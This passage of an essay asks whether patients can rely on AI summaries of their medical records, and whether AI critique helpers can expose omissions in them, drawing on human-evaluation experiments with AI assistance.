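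A helper could turn the nodule into a question for the patient's doctor, so that she doesn't have to judge it herself. An automated checker could do the same with the omissions it flags. This would not work for findings that matter only in combination. For example, four clinics might each record a weight that looks normal, while together the four weights show that the patient has lost 10 kg in a year. Wu and colleagues describe the same difficulty with novels, in which a major theme can develop through details too small to appear in any chapter summary.

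The premise that the helper reports omissions is at least plausible, since most of the AI criticisms in Saunders and colleagues' experiment were about missing content. But their evaluators could check each criticism against a short, ordinary text. A patient would have to check it against the notes she was trying to avoid reading, and even clinicians often reject the omissions that automated checkers flag. The helper also can't report anything from records it never received. And if it overlooks the nodule, the patient can't tell that its list is incomplete, just as she couldn't with the summary.

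The premise that the reader will make an effort to check looks weakest for an ordinary summary. Participants in these experiments were paid, and checking was their whole task. Saunders and colleagues told evaluators to take enough time to find nearly every flaw, which took up to about ten minutes per summary. Bowman and colleagues' participants exchanged an average of about 11 messages with the AI per exam question. Patients have more at stake than these participants, and someone facing surgery may well spend an evening on her record, but a patient who believes her visit was routine has little reason to check the summary.

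*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment in which inexperienced reviewers had ten minutes to decide whether each court file met a list of legal requirements. If they ran out of time, the software marked the remaining requirements as satisfied. Patients who act on a half-checked summary similarly treat the unchecked statements as correct. A more cautious design would label those statements as unchecked, though this would not reveal omissions.

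Researchers can tell when participants reach a wrong verdict because they choose questions with known answers, so they can compare methods and drop those that don't work. Patients rarely get this kind of feedback, especially about omissions, and every summary that seems fine may make them more confident in their way of checking. A doctor could provide some feedback by going through one summary with the patient at the next appointment and explaining what it left out, much as Bowman and colleagues showed participants the right answer after each question.
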